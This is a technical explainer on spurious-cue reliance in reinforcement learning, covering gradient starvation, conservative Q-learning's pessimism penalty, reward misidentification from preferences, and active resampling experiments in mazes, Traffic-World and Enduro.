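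Gradient starvation occurs when a feature that a model has already learned removes the error from which it could have learned others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and showed that features present in every example of a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. In its illustration, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures whose brightness also revealed the answer. The network learned to use brightness but not whiskers or body shape, although these were still in the pictures.

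In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define the effect more precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two linked features of unequal strength. The proof again assumes the neural tangent kernel regime and also assumes a penalty on large weights.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two crescent-shaped groups of points that a network had to separate. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer didn't help, nor did a different training algorithm or several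 standard ways of limiting overfitting.

Longer training did not help because the horizontal coordinate alone could separate all of the training points. Unlike in the junction example, no rare cases with a high loss were left to correct the network.

Gradient starvation doesn't account for every shortcut. *Don't Blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear task that the proof by Pezeshki and colleagues doesn't cover. A model trained in the standard way relied on the shortcut and did worse than chance in the test, even though a perfectly reliable feature was available. With a modified loss function, the linear model used the reliable feature and made no errors. The choice of loss is therefore part of the cause, at least in that example.

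### Large models can memorise the exceptions

Even if training continues until the loss on the rare cases is close to zero, the agent may not have learned to look for the cheese. A large network can memorise 200 episodes and still rely on the corner in all the others.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in image classifiers in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. One task was to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not. Blond men were rare in the data, so gender was a spurious cue for hair colour. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally, varied the width of the network, and measured the error on whichever group the network classified worst.

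The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. The widest ones had an error of more than 60%, even though they made no mistakes on the training photographs. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit all the training data. Larger models had lower average error, however.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that relies on the spurious cue has to memorise only the rare cases where the cue fails, while one that relies on a true but noisy feature has to memorise every case in which that feature is unclear, including many of the common ones. They prove a version of this for a linear model. In simulations, larger models were no longer worse than smaller ones once all groups were the same size.

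However, making the network smaller doesn't solve the problem under ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found a poor worst-group error at every network size when rare groups got no extra weight. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, but if they are only a few percent of the data and count no more than other cases, getting them wrong adds little to the average training loss.

Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the size of the weights. In the image data they studied, a classifier needs larger weights to separate many examples than to separate a few. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the common cases and the true feature only for the rest. Gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so even infinite training doesn't stop the classifier from relying on the cue here. The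 junction example is too simple to show this, because all of its common cases are identical.

A model can favour small weights even when its training doesn't penalise large ones. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that unpenalised linear regression with enough data hardly relies on the spurious cue, but that adding a penalty on large weights makes it rely on the cue. They then show that a very wide model with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like the penalised regression even when its own penalty is zero. They also show that, given enough data, the penalty with the best ordinary test score lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the cue. The proofs cover only these simple models, but a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on photographs also relied on the cue with almost no penalty.

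In the maze, a low training loss on the varied-goal episodes is therefore only weak evidence that the agent has learned to look for the cheese.

### Imperfect and perfect cues

All of these corrections depend on the cue sometimes being wrong. The corner in the offline maze data is an imperfect cue because 200 episodes can contradict it. A perfect cue has no exceptions in the training data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines this case as one in which some combinations of cue and label are absent. In some of Langosco and colleagues' online experiments, the cheese was always in the corner, which made the corner a perfect cue.

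Without the rare cases, the gradients at the start of training in the junction example are 0.5 for the corner cue and 0.1 for the goal cue. Every remaining case is the same, so the two weights keep growing in a ratio of five to one throughout training. If the cheese then lies in the opposite direction from the corner, z = w_c − 0.2 × w_g, which is 96% of w_c. The model still picks the corner, with more confidence the longer it has trained.

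Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, arrive at the same distinction by considering the amount of data instead of the training time. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the bits needed to encode each label given the rule's prediction. A complicated rule that predicts better pays off once the number of examples N exceeds

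N* = (extra bits to describe the complicated rule) / (bits it saves per example)

At the junction, always predicting "towards the corner" with 96.8% confidence gives an average loss of 0.20 bits per example, while the cheese rule gives zero loss. If the cheese rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), its lower loss would make up for the longer description after about 4,900 examples. If the corner were a perfect cue, the cheese rule would not reduce the loss, so no number of examples would make up for its longer description.

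Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits, where a network had to tell small digits from large ones and colour was an imperfect cue. With little data the networks used colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. They switched sooner when colour was less reliable. When the images also contained complex watermarks that helped to predict the label, networks given more data eventually switched from shape to the watermarks, so more data doesn't always favour the true feature. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

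When the cue is perfect, which rule the agent learns depends only on its built-in preferences. These come from the network's design, its input format, the training algorithm and the random seed. Changing the seed alone changed the choices of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained.

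## How rewards, value estimates and pessimism pass the cue on in offline learning

In the junction example so far, a model learned to predict which way the correct path leads. An offline reinforcement learner instead estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. The mouse received a reward only at the cheese, but with expert recordings this does little to protect the learner from relying on the corner cue. Nearly every recorded action led to the cheese, so nearly every recorded action looks good.

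### Q-values and the Bellman target

The estimate for an action is called a Q-value. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. Gupta and colleagues trained their maze agents with a form of Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards a number called the Bellman target:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward on this step, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions *a′* available in *s′*. If the step ends the episode, the target is just *r*.

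In this way the value of the cheese spreads backwards along the path. The step onto the cheese has a target of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step before it has a target of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because it earns nothing itself but leads to a state worth 10. A step with ten more to follow has a target of 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or 9.04.

The maximum covers every action, including unrecorded ones, whose values the network can only extrapolate and may greatly overestimate. The maximum tends to pick out these overestimates, and the target then passes them on to earlier steps. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), who address this problem in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an online agent, unlike an offline one, can correct such an error by trying the action and observing its value.

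### What conservative Q-learning adds

Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty that lowers the estimates of unrecorded actions. This is often called pessimism. Gupta and colleagues used CQL for the maze. For a recorded step with action *a*, the loss is

L = ½ (Q(s, a) − y)² + α × [ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum runs over all possible actions *a′*.

The squared part is the Bellman error. Minimising it moves the estimate for the recorded action towards its target and doesn't directly change the estimates for other actions.

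The expression ln Σ exp Q(*s*, *a′*) is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it mainly lowers the highest estimates. Subtracting Q(*s*, *a*) raises the estimate for the recorded action again, so the reduction falls on the other actions. Levine and colleagues note that without this subtraction, the estimates tend to be far too low. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. Gupta and colleagues tried values of 1 and 4 for the maze and chose 1.

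Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. They also prove that CQL makes the recorded actions look better, relative to other actions, than they are.

The penalty has a familiar form if one rewrites it:

ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) = −ln [exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)]

The fraction on the right is the probability of the recorded action under a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q. Its negative logarithm is the usual loss for behavioural cloning, with Q-values as the scores. The CQL loss is therefore a Q-learning loss plus a cloning loss, and the cloning part doesn't depend on the reward.

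### The junction in numbers

Suppose the mouse stands at a junction with two branches, one towards the corner and one away from it. Whichever branch leads to the cheese, the mouse takes eleven steps to reach it. As in the earlier example, the cheese lies away from the corner in 3.2% of cases.

Gupta and colleagues made their recordings with a PPO agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Suppose this expert always goes straight to the cheese. It then moves towards the corner only when the cheese is in that direction, and away from the corner only when the cheese is in the other direction. In the recordings, both actions always have a target of 9.04.

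A network that gives both actions a value of 9.04 in every maze would therefore have no Bellman error at this junction. The actions are not equally good, but only a walk to an empty corner could reveal the mistake, and the expert never took one.

The next example is a varied-goal episode in which the cheese lies away from the corner. The network has so far learned to favour the corner by 3 points. The table shows how strongly each part of the loss raises or lowers the two estimates when α = 1.

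| | Towards the corner (not recorded) | Away from the corner (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 9.04 | 6.04 |
| Bellman target | none | 9.04 |
| Push from the Bellman error | 0 | +3.00 |
| Push from the penalty | −0.95 | +0.95 |

Minimizing the Bellman error raises the right action's value estimate, but only to 9.04, where it equals the wrong action's. Only the penalty directly lowers the wrong action's estimate, and it does so because the expert chose the other action, not because the corner was empty.

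In the 6,000 fixed-goal episodes, the same penalty lowers the estimate for "away from the corner". A network that ignored the cheese would give the same two estimates in every maze. The Bellman error alone would leave them equal, so this network's preference for the corner comes entirely from the penalty. With the penalty at α = 1, the average loss is lowest when the estimates are 9.11 for "towards the corner" and 6.92 for "away from the corner", a gap of 2.2. The gap is 2.9 at α = 4 and approaches 3.41 as α grows further, which is the value where the corner weight stopped growing in the earlier prediction example.

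The true difference between the actions is much smaller. A mouse that takes the wrong branch can turn round after one step and reach the cheese two steps late. Its return is then 10 × 0.99¹², or 8.86, only 0.18 less than the 9.04 for taking the right branch. Even if the record included some wrong turns, Q-learning would get only a weak signal favouring the right branch, because the Bellman target is calculated as if the mouse will correct its mistake.

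A network that takes the cheese into account can reduce the penalty in both kinds of episode. Because the penalty is the same loss as before, whether a network learns to do this in time again depends on the relative influence of common and rare cases on training.

Longer training has a drawback in CQL that it doesn't have in plain cloning. An unrecorded action has no target value to stop its estimate from falling, so the penalty keeps lowering it. Gupta and colleagues report that after a certain point in training, the network over-optimises the penalty and the agent often earns less reward.

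All of this was calculated for one simplified junction, not measured in a trained agent. A real maze agent has more than two actions, and its targets change during training because they depend on its own estimates.

### What an online agent would find out

A corner-seeking agent that learned online in the same mixture of mazes would sometimes find the corner empty. If it stayed there until time ran out, its return would be 0, compared with its estimate of 9.04 at the junction. Half the squared error, as in the Bellman part of the loss, would be about 41.

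The recordings never produce an error that large. The mouse always gets its 10 points, so an agent that ignores the cheese can only be wrong about how long this takes. If the cheese is 20 steps away instead of the expected 10, the return is 8.18 instead of 9.04, and half the squared error is 0.37, less than a hundredth of what it would be for the online agent.

A more confused online agent also makes more mistakes, because it visits more empty corners. Offline, the number of informative episodes is fixed at 200 or fewer. But acting helps only if some mazes have the cheese away from the corner, as the online experiments of Langosco and colleagues showed.

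### Offline methods and cloning on new levels

CQL often does better than cloning when training and testing take place in the same environment, as one might expect, since it includes a cloning loss and also uses the rewards. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze by combining parts of mediocre recorded routes. Cloning scored 0 in both medium-sized versions, while CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7.

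On unfamiliar levels the order is often reversed. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using all 16 Procgen games. They trained each method on a million recorded steps from 200 levels and tested it on 100 others. One dataset came from an expert PPO agent. The other mixed the expert's steps evenly with those of an earlier version that performed half as well. The average returns in the maze game were as follows:

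| Training data | Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Behavioural cloning | 9.00 | 4.46 |
| Expert | CQL | 7.34 | 3.04 |
| Mixed | Behavioural cloning | 7.80 | 4.77 |
| Mixed | CQL | 3.77 | 1.97 |

A solved maze is worth 10, so the cloned expert solved about 45% of the new mazes and CQL about 30%. Cloning also did best on average across the games, but not in every game. For example, after training on expert data, CQL scored 22.4 on new levels of the shooting game StarPilot, while cloning scored 17.7.

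Mediratta and colleagues believe pessimism explains why offline RL methods do worse than cloning in new environments. A method that avoids unrecorded actions may fall back on poor ones in an unfamiliar state, whereas a cloned policy does what the expert did in the most similar state it knows. The maze results give this only limited support. With expert data, cloning scored 4.5 points lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, and CQL scored 4.3 points lower, so CQL did worse on new mazes mostly because it had already done worse on the training mazes.

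Later work still uses cloning as a baseline. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), it scored 4.03 on new mazes, close to the earlier figure. A method that trains the agent inside a learned model of the game did better than the offline reinforcement learning algorithms in all seven games tested. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) emphasises the policy more than the value estimates, and finds that offline methods often do poorly because the policy generalises badly to states outside the training data.

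None of these comparisons tests a skewed goal location. The standard Procgen maze places the cheese randomly in both training and testing, so the scores measure how well agents handle unfamiliar mazes, not whether they rely on the corner.

### What pooling the recordings hides

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gives a theoretical reason why offline methods can fail on new levels. It considers recordings from several environments, pooled without any label to show which environment each came from. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can't distinguish such a dataset from recordings of a single "average" environment. If all environments are equally likely, the average reward for an action is

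r̄(s, a) = Σ μ_c(s, a) r_c(s, a) / Σ μ_c(s, a)

where r_c is the action's average reward in environment *c* and μ_c is how often the recordings from *c* contain it. An environment in which the expert avoided the action contributes nothing to this average, however badly the action would have turned out there.

Their example has two environments and three actions. Each of the two outer actions was recorded only in the environment where it earns 1, so in the pooled data both appear to always earn 1. The middle action appears to always earn 0, because it was recorded only in the environment where it earns 0. An agent that learns from the pooled data therefore chooses between the outer actions and earns 0 on average across the two environments, while always choosing the middle action would earn 0.5.

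The two branches at the junction are like the outer actions, since each appears only in recordings where it succeeded. But the agent in the theorem can't observe which environment it is in, while the maze agent's observations include the cheese, so the result applies to the maze only to the extent that the network has failed to use that information.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the recordings from each environment separate, estimating a policy's value pessimistically in each, and choosing the policy with the highest average estimate. They prove that one part of the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of environments, and the other depends on how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. They assume that the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution. Moving the cheese away from its usual corner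 breaks that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover a skewed goal location.

### The structure of pessimism

Wang and colleagues keep pessimism in their method and argue that it can help generalisation. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it is applied consistently across equivalent situations.

They tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder sits on the circle. Training used four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and testing used positions all round the circle. Turning the whole scene doesn't change the problem, so a good agent should respond the same way at every angle.

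The researchers trained a network to reproduce value estimates that they had deliberately made too low. In the symmetric version, they lowered the estimates in the same way at all four positions. In the asymmetric version, the reductions differed between positions. They measured pessimism by the largest reduction.

| Largest reduction | Test return, symmetric | Test return, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
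| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The row for a reduction of 1 is the most informative because both networks had perfect returns at the training positions, so the difference of 0.31 is entirely a failure to generalise. With a reduction of 10, the asymmetric network no longer did well even in training. The figures are averages over 50 random seeds.

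Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily strong without harming generalisation, as long as the best action stays far enough ahead of the others. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks and to problems with an exact symmetry of this kind.

In real offline learning, the recordings determine which estimates the penalty lowers, and they may be skewed. The researchers therefore recorded the arm at only one shoulder position and trained it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. With expert recordings, the test return was 0.49. Adding rotated copies of the recordings raised it to 0.94. A consistency loss, which penalises the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy, raised it to 0.98. The consistency loss made a bigger difference with a mixture of good and poor recordings,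 where the return was 0.34 with neither technique, 0.68 with rotated copies and 0.96 with the consistency loss.

This experiment doesn't test a skewed goal location either, since the hand's target was always the centre of the circle. But the maze penalty is similarly asymmetric, because it lowers the estimated value of moving away from the corner in thousands of episodes and of moving towards it in at most 200, although neither direction is better in itself. If the argument carries over, the penalty would have to apply equally to both directions to fix the maze agent, and weakening it would not be enough.

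### Rewards learned from preferences

So far the recorded rewards have been correct. When nobody can write down a suitable reward, developers often have people compare pairs of recorded runs, then train a reward model to predict which run they prefer. The usual formula is the one Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices between objects, except that a run's score is the total reward the model gives it. An agent then trains on the model's rewards.

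The corner cue can enter at this stage. If a person prefers a run that reaches cheese in the corner to one that gets stuck, a reward for reaching the cheese explains the choice, and so does a reward for reaching the corner. If the model learns to reward reaching the corner, even an agent that learns online will not discover the mistake, because the model will reward it for standing in an empty corner.

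*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Tien, He and colleagues (2022) examines this kind of failure in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers used a known true reward to generate 52,326 preferences for each task. They trained one policy on the reward learned from these preferences and another on the true reward.

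| Task | Accuracy on unseen preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to measure progress by the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance between them, which is the right measure. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and sometimes behind it.

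A poor policy could also result from poor training on a good reward. Tien and colleagues checked for this by scoring both feeding policies with the learned reward. The bad policy got 277 points and the good one 124, so training had maximised the wrong reward. The failure also differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the training reward is correct.

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the arm's movements. The reward model also received the joint angles and speeds, which correlated with the preferences. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed these extra inputs. Accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor predictor of the policy's performance, and a more accurate reward model sometimes produced a worse policy.

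*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests a skewed goal location. In its Lava-Position task, an agent has to cross a row of lava through a gap and reach a goal square. The goal was in one particular place with 90% probability in training, but could be elsewhere in testing. The researchers also limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data, because real-world failures are costly and records contain few of them.

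They compared standard preference learning with their own method, IMPEC. IMPEC picks the runs whose ranking would be most informative for the reward model, ranks them from best to worst, and derives further preferences from that ranking. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody needs to compare A with C. Each method was allowed 600 comparisons. The policies trained on the resulting rewards had an average return of 3.51 with the standard method and 7.21 with IMPEC. Two other methods of choosing comparisons reached 3.60 and 4.66.

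These averages come from five seeds per method. The difference between IMPEC and the standard method had a p-value of 0.01 in Lava-Position, but 0.08 or more in each of the other five tasks. Lava-Position is the task most similar to the corner maze. However, its policies learned online after the reward model was trained, and its goal was away from its usual position far more often than the cheese was.

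Chen and colleagues also tested whether more preference pairs would help the standard method, using the smaller budget of their easier tasks. Some runs still failed with six times as many pairs as IMPEC started with. The results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with ten times as many.

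## The skewed maze dataset and the effect of resampling it

The 200 varied-goal episodes contain evidence that the cheese matters and the corner doesn't. Gupta and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn this from the same 6,200 recordings if training sampled them in different proportions. Earlier researchers had reduced causal confusion by giving extra weight to examples that break a misleading correlation, but they had to know the correlation beforehand. Their success shows that a fixed dataset can produce a less confused agent. Gupta and colleagues took this as a hint that the confusion may come mainly from the training procedure, and looked for a way to find the useful examples automatically.

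### The maze experiment

The paper's main text gives 6,000 fixed-goal and 200 varied-goal episodes, but the appendix reverses these counts. The main text is almost certainly right, because with the appendix's counts the corner would be a useless cue in about 97% of episodes and the agents would have had little reason to go there.

Each agent consisted of five Q-networks trained with CQL, the pessimistic method from the previous section. To act, the agent averaged the five Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest average. The agents trained with uniform sampling also had five networks, so the ensemble can't explain a difference between the two groups. Gupta and colleagues trained every version with nine random seeds and averaged the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

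The researchers tested the agents after every epoch (a fixed number of training steps), both in mazes with the cheese at the top right and in mazes with the cheese in a random place. They trained the agents until the reward stopped rising, rather than until the loss was low. Because the reward can fall again in offline training, they counted one method as better than another only if it stayed ahead for at least two evaluations in a row.

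They also tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the CQL penalty for uniform sampling, then kept the same settings for active sampling, so the tuning didn't favour their own method.

### How active sampling works

Active sampling draws a stored transition more often when the model is uncertain or wrong about it. In the maze, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train all five networks for one epoch with uniform sampling. Untrained networks disagree for arbitrary reasons, so their disagreement is a poor guide at first.
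2. Give every transition in the dataset a score.
3. Divide each score by the sum of all scores, which turns the scores into probabilities.
4. Draw a batch of 2,048 transitions with these probabilities and update all five networks on it, using the ordinary CQL loss.
5. After eight updates, score the whole dataset again with the updated networks.

Gupta and colleagues compared three scores. The first, temporal-difference error, is the gap between the Bellman target for a transition and the current estimate. It comes from prioritized experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced for agents that learn from their own stored experience. The other two measure how much the five networks' estimates vary, "Variance-data" for the recorded action and "Variance-greedy" for the action the agent itself would choose.

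The obvious measure of disagreement is the variance of the Q-values. But each network calculates its targets from its own estimates, so one network's values can all be higher than another's by the same amount. Such an offset makes the networks look as if they disagree, although they rank the actions identically. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the advantage, which compares an action with the average for that state:

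A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ Q(s, a′) × p(a′)

Here p(*a′*) is the probability of action *a′* under a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp Q. The offset appears in both terms and cancels. The following invented example has two networks at a junction, with the value of going towards the corner first and the value of going away from it second:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Variance of Q, towards the corner | Variance of advantage, towards the corner |
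|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference, different offset | 9 and 7 | 7 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite preferences | 9 and 7 | 7 and 9 | 1 | 1 |

The Q-values have the same variance in both rows, but only the disagreement in the second row would affect what the agent does.

Gupta and colleagues also give the advantage a causal interpretation. In medicine, the effect of a treatment is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it, for patients of the same kind. If the action is the treatment and the return is the outcome, the advantage is a similar comparison, and active sampling is like choosing which cases to study next. The analogy is weaker in the maze because estimating a treatment's effect from records requires similar patients who did and didn't receive it, and an expert mouse almost never takes the wrong branch.

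### What resampling changes

The junction example from earlier shows why the proportions matter. Suppose that every varied-goal transition contradicts the corner rule, and that all of these transitions get the same score, some multiple of the score for a fixed-goal transition. If the model ignored the cheese, the weight on the corner cue would then stop growing at the following values:

| Score relative to a fixed-goal transition | Varied-goal share of a batch | Varied-goal transitions out of 2,048 | Limit of the corner weight |
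|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform sampling) | 3.2% | 66 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 25% | 512 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 50% | 1,024 | 0 |

An error-based score can weight varied-goal transitions about 30 times as heavily as fixed-goal ones without anyone setting that ratio. In the earlier CQL example, a network that ignored the cheese learned values of 9.11 for going towards the corner and 6.92 for going away from it. The Bellman target was 9.04 for whichever action the expert took. The error is therefore 0.07 in a fixed-goal episode and 2.12 in a varied-goal episode, about 30 times as large. Sampling in proportion to the error would fill half of each batch with varied-goal transitions, and training would no longer favour the corner.

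Once that preference had gone, the two kinds of episode would have similar errors again and sampling would move back towards uniform. A network that still ignored the cheese would then start to favour the corner again. Regular rescoring would detect this, and the only stable solution is to use the cheese.

Prioritized experience replay normally includes a correction that would undo much of this. As Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe it, each drawn transition *i* gets a weight proportional to

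(N × P(i))^−β

where N is the number of stored transitions and P(*i*) is the probability of drawing this one. If β is 1, a transition that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts only a tenth as much each time. The average update is then the same as with uniform sampling. Gupta and colleagues set β to 0 in the version of their method modelled on prioritized replay, because training worked better that way. Without the correction, active sampling does more than present the data in a more efficient order. It changes the objective, because errors in the varied-goal episodes now count for more.

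### Results in the maze

When the cheese was in the usual corner, uniform and active sampling did about equally well, and the reward stopped rising after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps. When the cheese was in a random place, active sampling matched uniform sampling's best reward in half as many steps. Uniform sampling eventually reached a similar level, so the advantage of active sampling in this test is mainly speed. *Training efficient agents for long-term decision making*, an Oxford thesis whose first chapter covers the same kind of uncertainty-based resampling, also presents the benefit as sample efficiency.

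Agents that were trained with uniform sampling and earned lower rewards when the goal was placed randomly could still reach the top-right corner of difficult mazes, so they were confused only about the goal.

The agents had also seen the varied-goal episodes many times by then, even though these episodes were a small part of every batch. Gupta and colleagues describe maze episodes as lasting about 20 to 30 steps. If the average is 25, the dataset has about 155,000 transitions, and uniform sampling has drawn each one about 130 times by training step 10,000.

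Rescoring takes extra computation. Each rescoring evaluates all 155,000 transitions, more than nine times as many as the next eight training batches contain. But evaluating a transition takes less computation than training on it, and variance-based sampling still reached uniform sampling's best score in less wall-clock time. Gupta and colleagues add that the scoring in their simple implementation could be made faster.

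Active sampling would help more than the final results suggest if a developer stopped training when the usual score levelled off. At 10,000 to 20,000 steps, both agents would appear fully trained in mazes with the usual goal, but the actively trained one would do much better with the cheese elsewhere. Uniform sampling produces a similar agent only if training continues well past that point.

Resampling can't help if the cue is right in every recording, because there are no exceptions to sample more often. An agent that learns online can train on new mazes instead, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies how to choose them by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets.

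### Scenario-by-scenario evaluation

Gupta and colleagues could see the difference between the agents only because they scored the two kinds of maze separately. For illustration, suppose that two agents always find cheese in the usual corner, but one finds randomly placed cheese 40% of the time and the other 80%. Their average rewards would be 9.81 and 9.94 out of 10 in a test with the same mixture of mazes as the recordings, but 4 and 8 in a test with only randomly placed cheese. The averages on the mixture would be similarly close for any two agents that differ only in the mazes with randomly placed cheese, because those mazes are rare.

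Scenario-by-scenario evaluation avoids this by testing the agent with and without the spurious cue and giving each case enough weight to affect the result. Active sampling doesn't require knowing the cue beforehand, as this evaluation does, so it can be used in more situations than the test that shows whether it worked.

The clearest example is Traffic-World, a small grid in which the agent drives along a row behind other vehicles, passes a traffic light and reaches a goal. Gupta and colleagues recorded 7,000 episodes, and the light stays green in most of them. In some, it turns red and the agent waits behind the vehicle in front. There are only a few in which it turns red when the agent is first in the queue.

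An agent could do well on such data by following the vehicle in front and ignoring the light. To make this easy to test, the researchers added a tile to the top-left corner of the picture. Like a brake light, it turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front is stopped or blocked. The rule "stop if the tile is yellow, otherwise go" gives the best action for 98% of the data points.

They then tested the agents in four scenarios and averaged the rewards. The last column shows what an agent that relied only on the tile would do.

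| Scenario | Traffic light | Tile | Agent relying on the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Green | Yellow | Stops for no reason |
| Clear road | Red | Grey | Runs the red light |
| Behind traffic | Turns red as the agent arrives | Follows the vehicle in front | Runs the red light if the vehicle ahead is moving |
| Behind traffic | Always green | Follows the vehicle in front | Drives correctly |

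Only the last scenario resembles most of the recordings. The tile rule can therefore be right 98% of the time in the data and still fail in up to three of the four tests.

With uniform sampling, agents that could see the tile needed four times as many training steps to match the performance of agents trained on pictures without it. With active sampling, they learned about as fast as uniformly trained agents that couldn't see it. Agents trained with either of the two variance-based scores found a good solution quickly. With the error-based score, some seeds succeeded very early, but the results varied so much that the average reward stayed below the maximum.

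Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the scores identified the right transitions by looking at those where the tile was yellow but the expert still moved forward because the square ahead was free. After one epoch of uniform training, these transitions were in the 98th percentile of the Variance-data scores. This is direct evidence that, at least in this rare case, the networks disagreed most where the cue failed.

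### Enduro, a cue that few games share

The third experiment used an existing dataset from Enduro, an Atari game in which the player overtakes cars on a winding road. Gupta and colleagues printed the player's previous action on each picture. Consecutive actions are often the same, so the previous action helps predict the next one without being a reason for it.

The researchers first trained agents on 20 Atari games, with and without the printed action. Only a few games showed the confusion they were looking for, which suggests that adding a strongly correlated cue is often not enough to cause it. They chose Enduro because the printed action consistently slowed learning and lowered the final reward there. They had also built the maze dataset and Traffic-World to produce confused agents. The experiments can therefore show whether active sampling helps once an agent is confused, but not how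 often offline agents become confused in practice.

In Enduro, active sampling improved the final result as well as the speed. All three scores led to a highest reward about 40% above that of uniform sampling. The researchers then trained agents on random parts of the dataset, with the rewards below:

| Share of the data | Uniform | Variance-data | Variance-greedy | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
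| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

Gupta and colleagues report that every kind of active sampling with 70% of the data did better than uniform sampling with all of it. Variance-data gave a higher reward with half of the data than uniform sampling did with 90%.

They conclude that collecting more data is unlikely to fix causal confusion if the data stay equally skewed. The table supports this only in part. With more data of the same kind, the reward rose from 470 to 660 under uniform sampling, and it also rose under active sampling. With the error-based score, going from 50% to 90% of the data raised the reward by 420, more than its lead of 320 over uniform sampling at 90%.

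The Enduro experiment is also harder to interpret than the other two. A racing game has no simple pair of tests like "cheese in the corner" and "cheese elsewhere", so the researchers compared total rewards. They included uniformly trained agents that couldn't see the previous action, but reported no such results for actively trained agents. If active sampling also raised the reward when the previous action was hidden, part of the 40% would be unrelated to causal confusion.

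Gupta and colleagues also used Enduro to test the uncertainty estimates. They trained an ensemble of three networks and another of ten on identical batches, using only one ensemble's estimates to choose the transitions in each run. The smaller ensemble learned faster with the larger one's estimates than with its own, although it still ended at a lower reward than the larger one. The larger ensemble took longer to reach its best reward when the smaller one's estimates were used. Because the batches were identical within each run, the choice of transitions must account for the change in speed. The larger ensemble's advantage shrank after a longer initial period of uniform training, presumably because the smaller ensemble's estimates had improved by then.

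### When the scores mislead

Rescoring the whole dataset every few steps may take too much computation for large datasets. In Enduro, Gupta and colleagues tested a version that updates only the scores of the transitions in the current batch, which takes less computation but leaves most scores out of date at any moment. The final reward was only slightly lower, but training took twice as many steps to reach it.

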